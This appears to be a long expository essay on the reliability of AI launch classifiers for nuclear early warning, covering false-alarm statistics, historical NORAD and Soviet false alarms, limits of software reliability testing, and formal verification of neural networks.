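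The right threshold also depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds. During the Cold War, US bomber crews would run to their aircraft and start the engines on very slight evidence, because they could reverse that step and had only minutes to escape. In a June 1980 memo published by the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it might look in retrospect. Launching missiles calls for much stronger evidence because nobody can reverse it. One classifier could support both decisions if it reported its score instead of only a yes or no.

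### Why most alarms would be false

How seriously a president should take an alarm depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the base rate with the two error rates. Here it reduces to a simple fraction:

share of alarms that are real = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms).

These numbers are illustrative, since no government publishes the real ones. Satellites pick up 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as test launches, fires and reflections. The classifier mistakes 1 in 10,000 of them for an attack and detects 99 percent of real attacks. The chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

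False alarms then come to 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. True alarms come to 0.99 × 1/1,000 = 0.00099 a year, or about one in a thousand years. So about 1 percent of alarms are real (0.00099 ÷ 0.10099). The developers could truthfully say that their classifier correctly identifies 99.99 percent of harmless events, even though about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Suppose that officers wait for a second sensor to confirm the first. The second sensor also detects 99 percent of attacks, and it wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If the two sensors err for unrelated reasons, confirmed false alarms fall to 0.0001 a year, and about 91 percent of confirmed alarms are real. But the pair misses about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

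That result depends on the sensors producing false alarms independently. If a common cause, such as a fault in a shared computer, triggers both sensors in a tenth of the false alarms, the share of alarms that are real drops to about 9 percent.

| Arrangement | False alarms per year | True alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 0.00099 | 1% |
| Two sensors that err independently | 0.0001 | 0.00098 | 91% |
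| Two sensors, with a common cause in a tenth of false alarms | 0.0101 | 0.00098 | 9% |

Improving the second sensor would hardly help in the last case. Even if it made no errors of its own, the common cause would still produce 0.01 false alarms a year, and the share of alarms that are real would stay at 9 percent. For an alarm to be more likely real than false, common causes would have to account for less than about 0.9 percent of the first sensor's false alarms. Engineers in this position should look for shared faults before they try to make either sensor more accurate.

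The yearly chance of attack is the least certain of these inputs, and people's estimates of it change with politics. In one week of a severe crisis, an adviser might put the chance of attack at 1 in 100. The first sensor on its own would produce about 0.002 false alarms in that week, so the adviser would now judge its alarm about 84 percent likely to be real, although the sensor is no better than before. If the adviser's fear is exaggerated, the alarm will seem far more convincing than it should. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been to avoid missing preparations for such a strike.

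### What NORAD counted

US warning centers deal with thousands of ambiguous events. In the 1970s and 1980s, a sensor report could lead duty officers at four command posts to hold a missile display conference, a call to compare what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that nobody had ever convened one.

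Marsh obtained the yearly counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers met 999 times about a possible threat and escalated six times. Marsh attributes the steady rise in the middle column to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference, so the rise doesn't mean that the equipment was getting worse.

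The counts leave out false information that computers and communications equipment generated on their own. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference in 1979 and the first half of 1980 arose from something a sensor had detected or from a change to the sensors. NORAD thought the equipment generated false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of this before June 1980. A computer fault can corrupt data from several sensors at once, so the official figures can't be used to work out what share of errors had a common cause.

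This gap undermines the most reassuring number from the period, Marsh's estimate of how often radar and infrared sensors would both give a false alarm at the same time. The estimate used a rate of one false alarm a year, based on the six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980 averaged over six years. If false alarms arrive at random and independently, the chance that the next one follows within 27 minutes, close enough to overlap with the first during a missile's flight, is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. An overlap would then occur about once in 19,000 years. But the calculation assumes independence and excludes sabotage and human error. If one in ten of those false alarms had a common cause, a double alarm would occur about once a decade.

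### Two faults inside NORAD's computers

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The best record is a memo from Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system, and the NORAD crew could not immediately tell that it was false. However, some satellite and radar data also went to other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed that these data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no matching launches. In less than six minutes the officers concluded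 that there was no attack.

Staff were testing software that simulated an attack when, for reasons nobody could explain, the simulation passed into the regular warning display. Many accounts instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. After a four-month inquiry, the NORAD commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both were at fault, and investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost of the separate test center that followed at $16 million.

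Accounts also differ on how strongly the forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces, although fighters and the president's airborne command post did take off. Brown wrote his memo within two weeks of the event, but as defense secretary he had a motive to reassure the president.

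The next failure occurred in transmission, after the computers had analyzed the data. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

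According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers decided that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. GAO lists that second incident as another threat assessment conference, but this is probably a mistake, because Brown's memo from the time, also published by the National Security Archive, mentions only a missile display conference.

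A perfect launch classifier would not have prevented the 1980 alarms. It would have correctly reported no launch, but the chip would still have altered the message on its way to SAC. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. Both commands then made simple changes. NORAD took the missile counts out of the test message, installed a display of outgoing warnings, and added a program to check that each message matched the data behind it. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

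### A reflection and a research rocket

Su and colleagues attribute the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, to a malfunction in Oko, the partly automated Soviet satellite warning system. By the usual account, sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensors, and the computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radars. Most of this story comes from the recollections of Petrov and other retired officers, because few Soviet records are public.

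A better classifier would have been more useful in this incident than in any of the others. It might have rejected the signal if its training data had included reflections at that angle, but otherwise it could have made the same mistake as the Soviet program. Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was a judgment about how a war would begin, which did not come from sensor data. That reasoning was also risky. An officer who relied on it would dismiss a real attack by five missiles, and would have had no reason to doubt NORAD's display in 1979, which showed hundreds.

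On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from a US submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase before the operators established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

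A launch classifier would have correctly labeled the Norwegian rocket a "launch", and the radar did not malfunction. The crew lacked information from a diplomatic notice, and sensor data alone could show whether the rocket was a threat only once it had flown far enough to reveal its course. US officers faced a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands area during training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers escalated to a threat assessment conference. A program that checked each detection against a list of announced launches could have helped in the Norwegian case, and it would not need machine learning.

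### Would an AI have believed the 1979 attack?

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, uses the 1979 incident to argue against relying on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all early-warning sensor data "would almost certainly have interpreted" the incident as a real attack. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. An AI that receives only that data cannot tell the two apart, so someone has to check other evidence. Lin worries that the AI's assessment would give national leaders false confidence.

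The logic is sound, and it applies equally to a person who sees only the same data. But the premise does not fit the 1979 case. The simulation reached NORAD's computers and displays, while the satellites and radars still correctly showed no missiles. Officers exposed the error by checking the same kind of data through a route the simulation had not contaminated, so they did not need evidence from outside the sensor data.

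Whether an AI would have reported an attack therefore depends on where its data came from. It would have found no attack if it had read the live feeds directly, but it could well have reported one, as Lin predicts, if its data had come from NORAD's computers after the simulation entered them. A system meant to combine all the data would more naturally draw on NORAD's computers, because NORAD was the only command post that received data from all the sensors. If the AI had received both the live and the simulated data, it would have had to resolve the conflict between them, and nobody can say how it would have done so. Lin's "almost certainly" is too strong for this incident, but it is a fair warning about an AI that relies on NORAD's computers for its data, which is a likely design.

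The usual reply is that better processing would resolve conflicting signals sooner and give leaders more time. Lin accepts that AI could speed this up, and the 1979 record offers some support. The mismatch was visible within one minute, but the official judgment took up to six. Software that flagged the mismatch immediately might have saved up to five minutes, half of the ten that a president might have to decide.

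The other incidents give the reply less support. On June 6, 1980, NORAD declared almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading. Faster analysis would not have shortened that delay much, because the analysis was already done. Software also cannot make radar confirmation of a distant launch arrive earlier. In 1995, the operators had to wait until the rocket's course became clear.

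The same time could also have been saved in 1979 without an AI that assesses whether an attack is under way. A short program could have shown officers that NORAD's display had 200 missiles while the radars had none. An AI that merged these inputs into a single probability of attack would hide the mismatch that exposed the error, unless its designers made it report conflicts separately.

Direct feeds do not fully protect against false data either, because it can enter at the sensor's end. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive describes a test of NORAD's computers in which an operator's error led a satellite ground station in Australia to set a switch wrongly and transmit test data as real. The test team recognized the mistake. If the data had looked like an attack, every command post with a direct satellite feed could have received the same false data, and officers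 would have had to wait for the radars to contradict it.

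## What testing can and cannot show

The false-alarm calculations assumed a classifier that mistakes 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack. A program office would have to check that figure by testing. A simple statistical rule gives the number of trials needed, and modern computers could run them in days. It is much harder to find enough recordings that resemble what the classifier will face in service, especially of a large nuclear attack, which has never happened.

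### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and each test case is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. The chance that it handles one case correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers choose n so that a component as bad as p would pass only 5 percent of the time:

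(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

If the component fails once, the testers need to run enough tests, n, that a component with failure probability p per test would have only a 5 percent chance of failing at most once. That chance is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 4.7. The number of tests required therefore rises to about 4.7/p, and a second failure raises it to about 6.3/p.

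| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A launch classifier needs two such tests because it can miss a launch or mistake a harmless event for an attack. The hypothetical specification required it to flag 99.9 percent of launches, so testers would need about 3,000 recorded launches with no misses. To show that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack, they would need 30,000 such events with no false alarms. At the assumed 1,000 ambiguous events a year, collecting them would take 30 years.

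Testers also have to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car whose records showed that it had failed but not whether it had raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even cautious calculations from such records could be dangerously optimistic. One reason is that a monitor good enough to meet its target might make only one kind of error. Unless the assessor can rule that out, a single error of the other kind can reduce the most cautious estimate of confidence to zero, and records that omit the type of error would not show that such an error had occurred.

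### The classic results of 1993

The best-known account of the problem is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be weak statistical evidence of the failure rate.

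Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyzed, removing six faults from a program cut its failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote can improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, independent failures would mean that two failed together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.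 One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior knowledge of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To justify an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours. They also found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to appear.

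Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive new inputs and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives an input once a day.

A launch classifier could be closer to the second kind of system. If each ambiguous event counts as one trial, it faces about 1,000 trials a year, or three a day. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per event could replay 3 million events in three and a half days, and a thousand such computers could replay 3 billion in the same time. But satellites would need about 3,000 years to record even the 3 million.

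In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so they thought the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer was right. They also rejected the claim, often attributed to them, that testing can never support a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000; the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defense laboratory, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

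### How much prior evidence helps

The 3/p rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statisticians object that this wastes evidence. They start with a "prior", a set of probabilities for how reliable the component might be, based on its design, its development and the record of similar systems. They then update the prior with the test results.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how an assessor's prior confidence in a self-driving car changes the number of test miles needed. Human drivers cause about one death per 92 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car kills no more often than that, the 3/p rule requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million. One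 who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million, more than the rule requires, because the method uses the worst case for whatever the assessor has not specified.

A failure can eliminate the advantage of the 90 percent prior. In another of their examples, a car has caused one death and its makers want to support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles. A standard Bayesian calculation with no strong prior requires 1.15 billion miles, in line with the 4.7/p rule. The cautious method requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90 percent prior.

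The amount of testing needed also depends on how much of the prior an assessor can defend. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many successes in a row would justify a 99 percent chance that a program handles its next 46 cases correctly. A common textbook prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, requires 4,602 successes. When they kept only a few features of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to between 39,000 and 47,000.

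Prior evidence can therefore reduce the number of trials needed, by a factor of four in the favorable car example. But tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million multiplies that number by a hundred. Much stronger prior evidence would save more trials, but the confidence would then come mostly from that evidence rather than from the tests. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially believe that before testing starts.

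Strong prior evidence is also harder to find for a neural network, because engineers cannot inspect its weights as they would ordinary code. The 90 percent confidence in the car example could come from a simple backup system that does not use machine learning. A warning office might instead cite its successful classifiers on earlier satellites. Under the model that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes in ten projects give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success, and that assumes it resembles the earlier ones.

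### Independent and representative trials

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. A satellite may take hundreds of images of one rising missile, but if the classifier recognizes the missile in the first image, it will probably recognize it in the next, so the sequence is closer to one trial than to hundreds. Many space launches are also alike. There are a few hundred a year worldwide, and in recent years about half have used the same rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9. Three thousand recordings dominated by Falcon 9 launches would show mainly that the classifier recognizes that rocket.

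Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated that if an assessor allows a 5 percent chance that successes come in clusters, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises with each success at first but eventually falls toward zero. Even a good component should fail eventually, so an extremely long perfect record begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the people scoring them are missing failures. In the extreme case, where all the trials succeed or fail together, a component that fails more often than 1 in 10,000 could still have a 99.99 percent chance of passing a test of any length. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors need evidence other than more successes of the same kind to rule out these explanations for a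 perfect record.

The trials must also be representative, with the same kinds of cases, in the same proportions, as real use. This condition is harder to meet because nobody knows what those proportions would be in a nuclear attack. Testers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and shorter-range missiles fired in wars. Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, with almost 200 ballistic missiles, is one of the closest recorded parallels to a large nuclear attack, but those missiles were conventional and flew a much shorter distance than an ICBM would. No satellite has recorded hundreds of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles rising together, perhaps while the attacker jams communications and blinds sensors.

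Simulation can fill the gap with as many scenes as testers want. However, if its programmers have made missile plumes too bright, every simulated plume will be too bright. Applying the 3/p rule to a million such scenes would count them as independent trials even though they all share the same error. Comparing simulated launches with real ones that the programmers have not seen would expose some errors for known missiles, but it could not check the simulation of an attack that has never happened.

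The 3/p rule assumes that cases arrive at random, but an attacker chooses which missiles to use, where to launch them from and in what weather. Suppose the classifier misses one launch in 10,000 on average, and all the misses involve one unusual flight path. An attacker who discovered this could use that path for every launch, and the miss rate in the attack could be far higher than the average.

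Even without an adversary, models lose accuracy when conditions change, an effect called distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues measured it in WILDS, a collection of test datasets published in 2021. In one test, a neural network identified how people used land or buildings in satellite photographs. It correctly classified about 60 percent of new images from the same years as its training data, but only about 53 percent of images taken a few years later. In Africa, the worst region, its accuracy on the later images was about 32 percent. This shift came only from the passage of time and differences between regions. Newer models have done better, and ordinary photographs differ from infrared warning data.

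The African result also shows why a single average is not enough. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for assessing machine-learning components in safety-related systems, estimates the probability of failure separately for each type of situation. A warning office could do the same for each combination of satellite, sun angle, cloud cover and missile type, but the amount of test data needed would grow quickly. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of twenty combinations, testers would need 60,000 suitable launches.

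### A feasible test programme

A warning office could still learn a great deal from the data it can get. The cheapest step is to replay archived data. Testers would run the classifier on years of satellite recordings withheld from its developers and check its results against radar tracks, launch announcements and later intelligence. They could then measure how often it errs on past events and compare it directly with the existing software. Replay cannot show how the classifier will handle new missiles, and it may miss problems such as late or incomplete data if the archive contains only cleaned-up recordings.

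*Shadow operation* would expose those problems. Engineers would connect the classifier to the live satellite feed and record its answers without showing them to the warning crews, who would continue to use the existing system. Three years at 1,000 ambiguous events a year would provide about 3,000 trials. If none produced a false alarm, testers could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 events, or about one false alarm a year. That bound would satisfy the hypothetical specification but is ten times looser than the rate assumed in the false-alarm calculation.

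A shadow trial also makes a classifier's answers easier to judge. Because the answers do not affect what happens next, analysts can check them against where the object went. When a self-driving car brakes, as Salako and Muhammad point out, nobody can directly observe whether it would have crashed otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened. In a shadow trial, analysts should check events on which the old and new systems agreed as well as those on which they differed, since both may have made the same mistake. Unless an attack happens during the trial, however, the trial provides no direct evidence of whether the new system would detect one.

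Testers can create some of the missing conditions by *injecting faults*. They could feed the classifier data from a failed sensor, delay or duplicate messages, or let a simulated attack leak into the live feed, as happened in 1979. In a copy of the full warning system, they could reproduce the 1980 chip fault. Such tests show whether the system detects a given fault and whether officers receive a clear warning about it, but not how often the fault will occur. Testers can inject only faults they have thought of.

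*Red-teaming* means asking a separate group to attack the system as an adversary would. Its members might search for a plume shape the classifier ignores, heat sources it mistakes for missiles, or ways to corrupt its training data. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which may be enough to stop a deployment. Finding no weakness proves much less, because a foreign government may have more time and money and better knowledge of its own missiles. The results also can't be used to estimate how often the system will fail in operation, because the team deliberately looks for the worst cases.

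*Retesting after each retraining* is necessary because evidence from the old version counts for the new one only to the extent that testers can show the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers release a new version after it completes the 69 million miles it needed. If an assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the original had strong prior evidence about its own design and the new version has only a weaker claim about how the two compare.

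Repeated testing also raises the chance that an inadequate system passes by luck. Suppose developers produce twenty inadequate versions, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. If each is tested on a new set of trials, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reusing the same trials would save data, but the developers would gradually learn what the test contains. An independent test group therefore needs fresh recordings, a record of every failed attempt and a stricter passing standard when there are many attempts.

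Together, these methods could support a limited claim, such as that a particular version rarely raises false alarms with current satellites in ordinary conditions. They could also show that it detects known missile types in the conditions tested. They could not reliably estimate its chance of missing a surprise attack.

### Who would run the tests in the United States

Each US military service has its own organization for operational testing, which means testing a system with its intended users in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major programs and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The director's office has reviewed infrared warning satellites. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

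In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The military services can still run tests, but fewer people outside them can question a test plan or notice unrepresentative trials. This would be a serious loss for a launch classifier, because people without clearance cannot inspect the classified data.

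The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office publishes guidance and tools for testing military AI. The guidance covers the model alone, the model inside a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operations. The office has also funded open-source software for testing image-recognition models, including on degraded images. These tools suit a launch classifier better than they suit most military AI, because a launch classifier also looks for objects in sensor data. But the guidance does not provide independent testers or set a passing score for nuclear warning. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under its research and engineering chief, whose organization also develops new technology.

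DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is working on methods that testers do not yet have. Its AI Quantified program, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail. Its SABER program aims to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. Both are research programs and do not certify systems for use.

The same institutions must also deal with AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) report that the Pentagon launched a program called Agent Network in June 2026 and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". After reviewing 240 testing practices, they concluded that agents undermine several assumptions behind established tests, including that the system in use is still the one testers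 examined. An agent that stores memories can change from week to week without an update. A launch classifier with frozen weights does not have that problem, so its test results at least apply to the component officers will use.

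## Mathematical proof and run-time checks for neural networks

Testing shows how a classifier behaves on only the inputs that testers try. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including any that an attacker might pick from that set. Computers can now produce such proofs for some image classifiers with millions of weights. But nobody can define the set of images that show a missile launch, so engineers also use run-time monitors, separate checks that flag doubtful outputs while a classifier is running.

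### What a proof establishes

A standard proof about a neural network shows that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. Engineers choose both sets. For the launch classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one recorded launch by at most one brightness step per pixel, and Y might contain every output in which "launch" scores higher than "not a launch". A proof tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, engineers can inspect it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X, even if X is infinite. The tool may also run out of time before it does either.

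A network small enough to check by hand shows what makes proof difficult. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y. The function ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

y = h2 − h1 + 0.2

Suppose a positive y means "launch", and engineers want to prove that y is positive whenever x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.4.

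The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, so h1 does too. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h2. The lower bound on y is then 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.5 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. Since that range includes negative numbers, the proof fails.

Yet the property is true. Neither ReLU ever receives a negative number here, so both pass their inputs through unchanged and

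y = (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) + 0.2 = 2·x2 − 0.3.

Because x2 is at least 0.2, y is at least 0.1. The interval method missed this because it combined the lowest h2, which requires x1 = 0.4, with the highest h1, which requires x1 = 0.6.

### Exact solvers, bounds and branching

In larger networks, many hidden units receive positive numbers for some inputs in X and negative numbers for others. Each such unit has two cases, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. An exact solver has to rule out every combination, although it can often discard many at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem. Their solver extended a standard algorithm for linear inequalities and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Splitting about 10 percent of the units often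 left the rest with only one possible case each.

Most of today's leading tools start with bound propagation, which resembles the interval method but carries formulas forward instead of single numbers. Let x1 in the small network now range from 0.3 to 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 can then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4, so h1 has two cases. Over that range, h1 never rises above the straight line 0.8 × (x1 − x2 + 0.1). Substituting the line for h1 gives

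y ≥ 0.2·x1 + 1.8·x2 − 0.38,

which is never less than 0.04. That is enough to prove y positive.

If the bound had been negative, the tool would have branched, solving the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 separately. When x1 ≥ x2, y is again 2·x2 − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. When x1 < x2, h1 is zero and y is x1 + x2 − 0.3, which is at least 0.3.

| Method, with x1 from 0.3 to 0.6 | Guaranteed lower limit for y |
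|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.2 |
| Bound propagation | 0.04 |
| Bound propagation with branching | 0.1, the true minimum |

Branching tightens the bounds but requires more computation, and in a bad case the number of branches doubles with each unit the tool has to split.

### Guarantees about distance

Another approach bounds how fast the output can change. If moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance, K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If the output at x is f(x), the output cannot reach zero at any input closer to x than |f(x)| ÷ K. In the small network, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so K is √2 × √2 = 2. At the center of the original square, where x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, y is 0.3, so y stays positive at every input less than 0.15 away. The corners are the farthest points of the square from its center, at a distance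 of 0.141, so this single calculation also proves the property.

Multiplying the layers' constants in an ordinary deep network gives a K too large for a useful proof, so engineers have to design the network to keep K small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, far more than the case-splitting tools can handle.

*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier that copes well with random noise. The system adds noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and reports the most common label. If a share p of the copies come out as "launch", and there are only two labels, the reported label cannot change within a distance of

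σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The system can only estimate p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying one image may take thousands of runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports cutting the computing time by nearly a factor of ten.

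The certified distances are also short. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified correct labels for 49 percent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, against changes of size up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, alters each number by about a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

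### From an aircraft network to image classifiers

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a large amount for certified aircraft hardware. As an experimental replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. Engineers had certified earlier versions of the system partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters, but simulation cannot rule out faults in cases that were not simulated.

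Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

In the most instructive result, Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks to the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The researchers then concluded that this behavior was acceptable, because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice. The search had exposed a mistake in the specification that nobody had noticed.

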